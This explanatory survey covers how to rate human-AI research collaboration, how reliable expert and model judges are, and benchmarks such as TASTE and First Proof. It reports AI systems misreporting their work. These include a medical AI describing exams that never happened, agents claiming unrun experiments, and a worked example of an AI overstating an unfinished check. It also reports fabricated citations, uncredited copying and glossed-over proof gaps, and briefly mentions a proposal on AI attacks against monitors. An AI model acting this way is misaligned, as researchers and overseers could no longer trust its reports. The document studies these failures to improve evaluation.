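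The correlations with the knowledge test show that students who could describe good collaboration also tended to practice it, at least in how they organized their work. Another expert graded the written diagnoses, and Meier and colleagues found no substantial correlation between those grades and the process ratings. They suggest that the diagnoses were hard to grade reliably, which could have hidden a real relationship. The study therefore leaves open whether higher process ratings predict better diagnoses.

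### Moving the scheme to a new setting

A team at the University of Patras worked with the original group to adapt the scheme for computer science students. In *Rating the quality of collaboration during networked problem solving activities*, Voyiatzaki, Meier and colleagues (2008) describe pairs of students who communicated by typed chat and a shared whiteboard while drawing a flowchart of binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list.

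People who type can't talk over each other, and their messages stay on the screen. Voyiatzaki and colleagues therefore replaced turn-taking with "collaboration flow", a rating of whether messages and drawings build on one another. The students in each pair had taken the same courses and had little separate knowledge to pool, so raters gave them credit under "knowledge exchange" for explaining their steps. "Argumentation" replaced reaching consensus and included checking that the algorithm would work. Raters also accepted pairs in which one student tutored the other, which the original scheme had counted as one partner dominating.

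The final scheme had seven dimensions: collaboration flow, mutual understanding, knowledge exchange, argumentation, structuring the work, cooperative orientation and individual task orientation. Rummel, Deiglmayr and colleagues (2011) report in *Analyzing Collaborative Interactions Across Domains and Settings* that raters in a first study of 22 pairs agreed well enough on overall quality but too little on some dimensions. The team then sharpened the definitions, added examples and wrote rules for unusual cases.

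The team then trained a rater who had not helped develop the scheme. This rater and an experienced one both scored 34 pairs, drawn at random from 101. Agreement ranged from 0.70 for structuring the work to 0.82 for cooperative orientation. Knowledge exchange reached 0.81, almost twice the figure for information pooling in the original test. The better handbook probably helped, but the task was also different, and the figure for task orientation used the average of the two students' scores, which reduces some disagreement. With 34 pairs, the confidence interval for an agreement of 0.70 runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.84, far narrower than in the original test. *Validating Empirically a Rating Approach for Quantifying the Quality of Collaboration* (Kahrimanis, Chounta and Avouris, 2012) later applied the approach to a larger sample of 228 pairs to study how the dimensions relate to one another.

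Kahrimanis, Mikroyannidi and Avouris (2008) had more trouble with another adaptation, described in *Assessing the Quality of Synchronous Network Learning Activities using Machine Learning Techniques*. They found five scoring levels too fine for many dimensions and used three. They dropped time management because their students had no strict deadline. Their two raters agreed poorly on whether a pair had applied its knowledge jointly, partly because joint work was hard to tell from one student's work. Anyone rating a researcher and an AI working together will face the same difficulty.

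Kahrimanis and colleagues also trained software to predict the ratings from counts of messages and drawing actions. Its predictions were right more than 90% of the time for the students' commitment, but only about 60% of the time for whether they had evaluated their solution together. The high figure may partly reflect a lack of variety in the ratings, since a score that hardly changes is easy to predict. Still, counts seem least suited to replacing a rater on critical checking, which is central to research.

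Rummel and colleagues caution that raters using such a scheme judge a pair against the best collaboration they could expect in that setting. They do not think an absolute standard is feasible. A 4 in combinatorics may therefore not be equivalent to a 4 in biology. Scores for AI may also become hard to compare over time, because raters will expect more as the models improve.

### From two people to a person and an AI

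Some of the nine dimensions apply almost unchanged to collaboration between a researcher and an AI. Information pooling works in its original form, because the researcher may know about an unpublished laboratory failure while the AI knows a theorem from another field. Reaching consensus may matter even more than it does between people. Under the handbook, partners should look for evidence against a view they already share, which is a useful safeguard when an AI readily agrees with whatever the researcher proposes.

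Raters can also assess mutual understanding when one collaborator is an AI, but they need different evidence of it. When a student says "I got it" and continues correctly, the partner has evidence that the student understood. An AI can fluently acknowledge almost anything, so raters should check whether its next step correctly uses what the researcher told it.

Turn-taking hardly matters in a typed exchange with a chatbot, but when an agent works alone for hours, it is important that it stops to consult the researcher at the right times. Hayati and colleagues found somewhat lower satisfaction in sessions where people and AI worked more in parallel (a correlation of −0.24), possibly because parallel work is harder to coordinate.

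Motivation is not a useful rating for the AI, because the original handbook measures it by signs of interest and enjoyment, which an AI can produce in any quantity without doing better work. Raters can still score the researcher's engagement, since a researcher who stops reading the AI's output is no longer checking it. Equal contribution is also a poor standard, because in the best session the AI may do nearly all the calculation while the researcher makes two decisive choices.

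The original scheme needs four more items, which rate whether the AI states its uncertainty, spots gaps in the researcher's argument, abandons an approach that has failed, and reports accurately what it did. Human partners should do these things too, but the original scheme has no separate scores for them.

Accurate reporting should be scored separately because an inaccurate report can look like excellent work. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested AI co-clinician, a Google system that talks to patients over live video. The system sometimes reported findings from a physical examination that never took place, apparently because they fitted the expected course of the case. The agents in *Into the Unknown* made similar claims about experiments, which the grader caught by checking their logs. A session record should also include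 such logs, and it should show what the researcher did outside the conversation. For example, one architect in the *Kolab* recordings took Claude's floor plan into a design program and rebuilt part of it there.

If evaluators want to compare sessions with and without AI, the raters should ideally not know which sessions used it. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), two trained raters scored group discussions without knowing which groups included AI personas, using five-point scales with a written description of each level. Hiding this is harder with research sessions, because the record includes the researcher's prompts.

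### Narrow items and broad ones

Shah and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the items. Doctors in training played patients in 20 scenarios and held 120 video consultations, some with AI systems and some with physicians. After each consultation, they filled in two forms. The general form asked broad questions, such as how clearly the doctor explained things, on a scale from 1 to 5. The case-specific form listed things to do in that scenario, such as asking a patient with back pain about fever. Each item on it was scored 0, 1 or 2, with a written anchor describing what earns each score.

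Two actors played each of ten scenarios, so Shah and colleagues could check whether both ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Tau ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 for the case-specific categories and was 0.92 for the total score. For the broad items, it ranged from −0.06 for addressing the patient's concerns to 0.86 for asking about family history. It was only 0.14 for clarity of explanation.

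The comparison slightly favors the narrow items because each case-specific category adds up several of them, which averages out errors, while each broad score is a single judgment. The actors also knew when they were talking to a human physician, so they could have agreed because both favored physicians. Each actor scored a different consultation, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in performance. The family history item did very well despite being on the general form, which suggests that what matters is how definite the question is.

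Broad scores may also reward fluency. AI co-clinician stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions. It scored 82% on the general form's rating of management plans, fairly close to the physicians' 90%. On the case-specific items for warning signs, it scored 67% and the physicians scored 87%.

Evaluators cannot copy this method directly for open problems, because the scenario writers knew the correct diagnosis when they wrote the items, and the actors knew it when they scored them. Specialists can still write narrow items about what is already known, such as whether the AI tested a proposed lemma on the smallest cases or noticed that a theorem requires a condition the problem doesn't meet. Shah and colleagues' criteria for a good item are useful here too: a rater can verify it from the recording, leaving it out could change a decision, and people with different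 styles can satisfy it.

### Scoring a short exchange

Suppose a researcher wants to prove a lemma that three colors are enough to color the points of any network of a certain kind so that no two linked points match. The researcher knows that each of these networks has a point with at most two links, and plans to remove that point, color the smaller network and put the point back. The point's neighbors use at most two colors, so a third is free. The researcher asks the AI whether this proves the lemma.

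The AI asks whether the smaller network is always of the same kind. The researcher finds an example where it isn't, so the proof has a gap. The AI suggests a more careful way to choose the point, then another, and both fail. The AI then concludes that removing single points is probably the wrong idea and proposes cutting the network in two. It says it believes the lemma but has no proof, only weak support from a program that found no counterexample among networks of up to nine points. According to its log, the program ran out of time before finishing the nine-point networks.

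| Item | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States uncertainty | Presents an unproved claim as established | Admits doubt but gives no basis for its belief | Separates proof from belief and gives the basis | 2 | 2 |
| Spots gaps | Accepts a flawed step | Raises a doubt but leaves the researcher to find the flaw | Identifies the flawed step | 2 | 1 |
| Abandons a failed approach | Continues after clear failure | Changes course late or only when told to | Changes course promptly and explains why | 2 | 1 |
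| Reports accurately | Claims work it did not do | Tells the truth but omits something important | Gives a full account that matches the record | 0 | 0 |

Both raters read carefully, but they score the gap in the proof differently. Rater A gives 2 because the AI's question pointed to exactly the right step. Rater B gives 1 because the AI only asked a question, and the researcher had to find the counterexample. A new handbook rule could settle this, for instance that a question counts if it names the step.

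The disagreement about when to change approach is harder to settle. Rater A considers the two extra attempts sensible variations, while rater B thinks the first failure should have ended the approach. They disagree about the mathematics, and since nobody has proved the lemma, neither can show that the other is wrong. The handbook could require raters to judge by what a competent researcher would have known at the time, but such researchers would still disagree.

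The raters agree about the report only because both opened the log. Both would probably have given it a 2 if they had read only the conversation. One of them might also lower the score for uncertainty, because the AI misstated its evidence. Shah and colleagues revised their items to avoid such double counting, and a rule that false reports affect only the last item would prevent it here.

Rater A's scores add up to 6 out of 8 and rater B's to 4. Neither total shows that the AI claimed a check it had not completed, so evaluators should report the items separately. Even trained raters often differ by one level. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders used a five-level scale to rate how much each of 20 participants had delegated to AI. They agreed on half of the participants and differed by one level on the rest.

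### Whether a model can do the rating

Each hour of recording takes two hours of an expert's time, so a model judge would save a lot of work. *CLARA* (Xie, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested one on ten group discussions between people, in settings from children's workshops to college classes. Two or three education researchers scored each discussion from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the same from the transcript, using the same definitions.

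Xie and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works with numerical scores and missing ratings. The table shows agreement among the experts, agreement with the model added as another rater, and how closely the model's ranking of the ten discussions matched the experts' average ranking.

| Dimension | Experts only | Experts and model | Rank correlation |
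|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (how the group handles it) | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Contribution (what each person brings) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Communication | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Constructive (goals and progress) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Climate (emotional tone) | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Context (who, why and where) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Compatibility (of working styles) | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

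Across all dimensions together, alpha was 0.64 with or without the model, so adding the model as a rater did not reduce agreement. But the overall figure overstates how closely the raters agreed. The experts' average score was 47 for conflict and 77 for compatibility, and raters who share only the view that conflict scores are usually lower will seem to agree. Within most dimensions, the raters agreed much less. The experts hardly agreed at all on context and compatibility, so matching them there would be little evidence that the model rates well.

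The model's scores were close to the experts' partly because it avoided extremes. Its scores for compatibility varied only half as much as theirs. A rater who gives every session a middling score will rarely be far off, but will fail to pick out a terrible one. The model's reasons sometimes differed from the experts'. On communication and constructive progress, it gave similar scores, but its written analyses matched the experts' analyses less well than those matched one another.

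Frontier models also struggled to predict from the *Kolab* recordings how satisfied each professional had been. Hayati and colleagues found that the predictions' correlation with the real scores was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.38 for GPT-6. The models predicted too many high scores. This does not prove that they would rate process poorly, since a good process rater might also disagree with a satisfied user. But a model that gives nearly every session a high score could not safely choose which ones an expert should read.

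## How far expert judges agree

Evaluators check model judges against experts, so the check is only as reliable as the experts' agreement with one another. If referees disagree about a proof, as First Proof's might, one of them is right, but researchers who disagree about whether a project is worth doing may never find out who was right. Baig and colleagues built TASTE from judgments of this second kind and had to discard most of them to get a set on which researchers usually agreed.

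### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which funds four-month research projects. They had Claude Opus 4.6 infer a question that might have motivated each proposal, added some questions of their own, and kept 45 questions in total. The model then wrote new proposals for these questions, and they kept three per question, or 135 in all. One of these proposals was to measure whether an AI gets better at attacking a monitoring system if it can see traces of how the system runs, such as its response times.

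Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four judges assigned to each question. Each judge scored the question's three proposals from 1 (typical of an AI model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four judges then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, six for individual rating and four for discussion.

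Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, leaving out ties. Comparing discussion partners would have been misleading, because one may have persuaded the other or given way out of politeness, and neither would show that a third researcher would agree. The other pair had not heard the conversation, so their agreement is better evidence about the proposals.

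| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The researchers at first agreed on 53% of comparisons, hardly more than the 50% expected from guessing (a kappa of about 0.06). Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only where researchers were strongly confident, from 59% to 68% (a kappa of about 0.36). Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence ratings for the improvement from 53% to 68%. How much discussion contributed is less clear, because the rise from 59% is based on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, and could easily be luck.

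Agreement may have started low partly because the proposals were so similar. The three for each question had been selected from 80 drafts, and 72% of all the scores were a 2 or a 3. Researchers who would agree on the best and worst of a random batch may well disagree about three finalists.

Low agreement can also make a comparison look like a tie. In a separate exercise, without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared the AI's proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each side won about half the time. However, the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Judges who are guessing will produce a tie even if one side's proposals are better, and Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise.

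### What the filtering leaves out

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had been strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals. The confident researcher's preference is the answer key, and researchers who were not in that person's discussion agreed with it 77% of the time.

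The 77% figure is approximate. Most of the pairs compare proposals for different questions, and often no outsider had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one outsider's score at random for each proposal and checked which was higher, even if the scores came from different people. They think this slightly understates agreement, because people use the scale differently. In their summary, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which a single outsider had scored both proposals. Agreement was only about 70% on the 52 pairs that remain when the four most frequent proposals are left out.

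All these figures describe fairly easy cases. After discussion, the researchers held 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They were strongly confident in only 65, and only 19 of those, about 5% of the total, also had the two-point gap. The benchmark therefore leaves out close calls and proposals nobody felt sure about, which may include some of the most original. A team deciding what to work on probably spends most of its time on close calls, where these researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance.

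Even after filtering, most of the outsiders' scores favored the proposal marked as worse in the key on 16 of the 92 pairs, and they were evenly split on six. A model that always picked the proposal the outsiders preferred would lose points on those 16 pairs, so a perfect score would partly mean matching the tastes of the people who supplied the key, one of whom supplied about 40% of it.

### How the models did

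Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs, showing each pair in both orders, with and without the questions. Fable 5 did best with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

This whole spread could be luck. If 19 people each flipped a coin for all 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%. But Fable 5 probably has some ability, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it scored 69% on the pairs from different questions when it could see the questions. The comparison with the researchers' 77% is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner and each model judged alone.

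Reversing the order of the proposals changed one model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, and the models most affected by order tended to be less accurate. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which both researchers and models had been told to disregard. This was the basis for 42% of the models' justifications for pairs from the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models' accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points, which is only about three of the 18 pairs.

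The models may also have weighed the proposals' merits differently than the researchers did. Baig and colleagues asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' preferences correlated strongly with their judgments of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' preferences hardly correlated with those judgments (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered more novel (0.36 to 0.51), but the models did not.

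Taste-Bench, a separate benchmark, ranks the models differently from TASTE. GPT-5.6 Sol is near chance on TASTE but leads Taste-Bench with 59.7%, according to *The Tasteful Agent* (2026). That is a better result than Fable 5's 60% on TASTE, because Taste-Bench counts an answer as correct only if the model chooses correctly with the options in both orders. Random answers would score about 25%.

### Two committees, the same papers

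Safety proposals may be unusually hard to judge because they depend on guesses about future AI. Even reviewers of finished papers, who can see the results, disagree a great deal. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014 its program chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits that experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes how later chairs repeated it on a larger scale.

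| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers both committees handled | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Each committee turned down about half of the papers that the other accepted. Committees that picked papers at random would have turned down about three quarters, so the reviewers did detect some differences between the papers. But they agreed mostly on which papers to reject. The 2021 figures slightly overstate the agreement because the 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew. Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery* that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

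The 2021 analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would choose papers more arbitrarily. Evaluators who use ratings to pick the best few research sessions or ideas should expect the same difficulty, because they are asking experts to separate good work from slightly better work.

Huang estimated from public review scores that two committees at ICLR, another machine learning conference, would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment with the usual four reviewers per paper.

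Journals show a similar pattern. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17 and the average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts. The 0.34 may be too high. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, possibly because small studies are more likely to be published if they find high agreement. In an analysis that gives large studies more weight, the correlation was 0.23.

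Experts agree much more on narrow questions. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had three experts grade social science studies produced by AI agents, using a rubric that covered points such as whether the available data could answer the question and whether the conclusions matched the calculations. The experts' average kappa was 0.67. The studies also varied widely in quality, which makes agreement easier. One of the two systems made a critical error in 72% of its runs and the other in 16%. Meier and colleagues' raters likewise agreed more about time management than about how well students pooled information.

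### What averaging can do

Averaging several raters' scores makes the result more reliable, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters, where r is the reliability of one:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Suppose that 30% of the variation in one rater's scores reflects real differences between research sessions and 70% is error, so the reliability of a single rater, r, is 0.3. Averaging the scores of three raters leaves the real part unchanged and divides the error by three, to about 23.3. The reliability of the average is then 30 / (30 + 23.3), or 0.56. With ten raters, the error falls to 7 and the reliability rises to 30 / 37, or 0.81. Going from one rater to three therefore raises reliability by 0.26, and adding seven more raises it by another 0.25.

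An acceptable level of reliability can take more experts than most evaluators can recruit. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of grant applications in which a single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.17 to 0.37. At those levels, reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, takes 6 to 15 reviewers. If the scores of TASTE's researchers were roughly bell-shaped, their 53% agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.09, and reaching 0.75 would take about 29 of them. When Baig and colleagues averaged the scores of strongly confident researchers with those of their discussion partners, agreement with outsiders did not improve (57% instead of 59%).

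The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which is no longer true once raters discuss their judgments. After adjusting for how harsh or lenient each reviewer was, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in individual scores in 2014 was common to all the reviewers of a paper. Each paper had at least three reviewers, so the formula predicts a correlation of at least 0.75 between the two committees' average scores. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a reliability of about 0.29 for a single reviewer.

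Cortes and Lawrence considered the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores consistent with their model's prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for two individual reviewers, and averages should correlate more strongly. A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved toward one another, so they agreed more than reviewers on separate committees would. Huang found a similar gap for 2021. The correlation between the NeurIPS committees implies a reliability of 0.26 to 0.32 for a single reviewer, while ICLR's scores, which reviewers could revise after discussion, suggested 0.38.

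Raters can share errors even if they never confer. Suppose real quality accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, a shared fondness for polished writing for 20%, and individual error for 50%. Any two raters then correlate at 0.5, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of ten raters a reliability of 0.91. But averaging only reduces the individual error, from 50 to 5, and leaves the shared bias at 20. Quality then accounts for 30 / (30 + 20 + 5), or 55%, of the variation in the average, and no number of raters could raise that share above 60%. AI judges are probably more prone to shared errors than people are. Ten copies of one model will repeat many of the same mistakes, and models from different companies, such as the four judges in *OpenProblemBench*, may share some too.

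### Noise or different values

Averaging experts' ratings makes sense if they disagree because they are tired, rushed or careless, but much less sense if they want different things from research. Suppose ten researchers rate two AI-suggested ideas. All ten give the first idea a 3, while five give the second a 5 and five give it a 1. Both average 3, but the first idea excites nobody and the second is what half of them were looking for. Someone choosing a research partner would want to know which half shares their preferences.

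Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements from transcripts of the TASTE discussions by main cause. In 37% of cases, the cause was something that more care or better information could fix: a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far the proposal answered the question. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In one discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step, while the partner disliked it because it wasn't novel. Both kept their rankings even though they understood each other.

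A further 23% of the disagreements were about facts that nobody yet knew, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. An experiment could show who was right, so these disagreements are neither careless errors nor differences in values. Until someone runs the experiment, the average forecast may be a sensible guide, but a wide spread of forecasts suggests that the experiment is worth doing.

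Area chairs at NeurIPS in 2021 gave a similar mix of reasons for the split decisions. Some papers were borderline, some had a flaw that only one committee noticed, and the committees disagreed about the value of others.

Cortes and Lawrence think conferences should keep some subjective judgment. If reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, because a kind of paper that one committee undervalues then has a chance with another. Cortes and Lawrence would have reviewers score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, and let the program committee decide how to combine the scores. This would also suit ratings of an AI's work, because researchers could apply their own weights to the scores.

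Ordinary review data can't show how much disagreement comes from noise and how much from values. Hesselberg and colleagues studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who were consistently far from their colleagues' scores. Another 24.1% came from applications that divided reviewers more than others did, and 55.2% remained unexplained. Values could still matter, because a reviewer who always favors bold projects would be close to colleagues on some applications and far from them on others, which would add mostly to the unexplained part. A reviewer having a bad day would also add to that part. Separating the two effects would require data on how the same reviewer scored the same application on different days, which the study didn't have.

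Evaluators could test whether disagreement between experts comes from noise or from lasting differences in judgment by asking the same experts again, after long enough for them to forget their answers. Suppose two researchers choose the same proposal in 60% of pairs. If each also repeats only about 60% of their own earlier choices, noise is enough to explain their disagreement. If each repeats 90%, most of the disagreement reflects a lasting difference between them, and averaging their choices would hide it.

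A lasting difference could still be about facts instead of values. To tell which, evaluators could ask each researcher to predict the results of each proposed project and rate the value of each possible result. Researchers who make different predictions but value the results alike have a factual dispute. Those who make the same predictions and still rank the projects differently disagree about values, and more data will not settle that.

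If an expert's tastes last, their past ratings should also help predict their next ones. Baig and colleagues came close to testing this when they showed models the researchers' earlier scores and comments along with the rubric. Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like. With only 92 pairs, either change could be due to chance. A model's failure to learn a researcher's taste also would not show that the researcher has none. A better test would have a few researchers each rate several hundred proposals, then check whether each researcher's early ratings predict their later ones better than their colleagues' ratings do.

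## Testing on solved problems whose solutions are unpublished

Researchers who disagree about a proposal may never learn who was right, but evaluators can choose a problem that someone has solved without yet publishing the proof. The problem is still open as far as the AI and the public know, but the graders can usually learn from the unpublished solution whether the claim is true and where the difficulty lies.

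Graders cannot rely on a withheld solution alone, because an AI may find a different proof, which an expert has to read, and the withheld solution may itself be incomplete. For example, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed a question about a weighted average of coin flips that each land heads with probability p. They asked for which p the average is at least p with probability at least p. Their solution proved this only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One AI system proved it for other values, including 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Three referees judged the mathematics correct and new, but a grader who only compared the AI's answer with the withheld solution would have marked it wrong.

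The question comes from First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round.

### An informal first round

On February 5, *First Proof* (2026) posed ten questions from mathematicians' research, and the organizers kept the answers encrypted until February 13. Each question had a proof of at most five pages. Anyone could try the questions with any AI and discuss the results on a message board, but nobody formally graded the attempts or verified how much people had helped the AI. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that the organizers sometimes could not tell the AI's work from its users'.

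In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos count two of the ten problems as "AI-solved", pending an audit, and warn that one prompt is not enough. Their result comes from three researchers working with AI, so it is not directly comparable to the result of an AI working alone.

Google DeepMind ran Aletheia without human help during the work. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the experts consulted accepted its solutions to six problems. It returned nothing on the other four, which spared the experts from reading four doubtful proofs. The six solutions came from two versions of the agent. One version solved four problems and the other five, and the team used its expertise to choose which solution to put forward for each problem. A researcher who ran either version alone would have had fewer correct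 solutions and at least one wrong one.

The experts were unanimous on five of the six. On Problem 8, in symplectic geometry, three outside specialists accepted the proof, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, so the team asked more people. In the end, five experts accepted it and two called it incomplete. Expertise did not explain the split, since three of the four specialists accepted the proof, as did two of the three mathematicians from neighboring fields.

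Feng and colleagues found that the seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. None claimed the argument contained an error, and most thought parts of it were vague. They differed over whether it was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard the team had asked them to apply. A clearer definition of that standard might have settled the disagreement, but more opinions would not have.

### A formal second round

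Referees for the second batch, in June 2026, graded each submission as "essentially flawless", minor revisions, major revisions, or "reject". A submission with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if a mathematician in the field could be trusted to repair it without anyone checking the repair. Otherwise it needed major revisions, or was rejected if its strategy wasn't clearly salvageable. The first two grades counted as passes.

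The organizers also ran the AI systems themselves. Each system had 24 hours for ten problems, with one attempt and no human input, and could use only publicly available models. Three of the four were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt for each problem. Thirty experts met at Harvard to grade the results, with two or three assigned to each submission. They knew the systems only by animal names. According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

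| System | Developer | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil lost its submission on Problem 6 to a server error. It would probably have passed, since it relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved that problem on its own. This is presumably why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as six or seven. Timeouts also damaged some of Momus's runs. Even without such technical failures, ten problems are too few to separate similar systems. A system that solves 60% of such problems on average would score from four to eight in about 90% of batches.

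The referees agreed far more than conference reviewers do. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists their individual recommendations. They disagreed on pass or fail for only one of 39 submissions, and on the exact category for nine. Of the 83 pairs of referees who read the same submission, 81 agreed on pass or fail. This gives a kappa of about 0.95, compared with 0.34 for the two NeurIPS committees in 2021. The agreement is probably partly because a proof either has a serious gap or doesn't. But the referees also worked in the same place and could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, so their judgments were not fully independent.

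### What a pass leaves out

A pass meant only that the mathematics was right or easy to repair. The organizers told referees not to rate a comprehensible, correct solution below "minor revisions", even if its writing or citations were bad. Referees criticized the citations in at least 11 of the 17 submissions that passed.

Problem 2 produced the worst cases. Richard Schwartz had published a proof that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, and asked for a proof of a variant. Three systems proved the variant by adapting his argument. Two never cited his paper, and the third cited it only as background to another part of the proof. ProofCouncil's solution followed Schwartz's proof line by line in places, and even used the same letters to label the points of a diagram. Abouzaid and colleagues say that such a solution from a human would have been flagged for plagiarism.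 A researcher who trusted the AI could therefore publish somebody else's argument without knowing it.

Bad citations can also hide a missing proof. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, the same model cited a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, at the point where the problem was difficult. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that error.

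The AI systems tended to prove routine steps in meticulous detail and skip the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". This makes spot checks unreliable, because if the only gap in a 12-page proof is on one page, a researcher who reads three pages at random will miss it 75% of the time.

A passing grade may also fail to show that a solution is unusually good. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 used a different approach from the contributors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

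### Separate scores in the third round

In October 2026, First Proof's organizers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof that used other people's ideas without credit no longer looked the same as one that credited them properly. *Third Batch Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) describes the new rules, which also allowed problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a submission counted as correct at 0.5 or above. An AI that submitted nothing scored zero, which was better than submitting a wrong proof.

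ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. ProofCouncil and MerLean both relied on GPT-6 Astra, so a harness can apparently lower a model's score as well as raise it. According to First Proof, GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36 and ProofCouncil $1,888, a difference of more than $900 for each of the two additional problems.

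Referees scored citations and exposition separately and found weaknesses in both. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, so at most four were both correct and properly credited. ProofCouncil's citations were adequate in seven solutions, but a third of its solutions received negative scores for exposition.

Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, which is no better than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten. Five submissions are too few to show whether Siege can tell when it is likely to be wrong. If the scoring penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, an AI should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A researcher who has to check each proof would want the AI to be more certain before answering.

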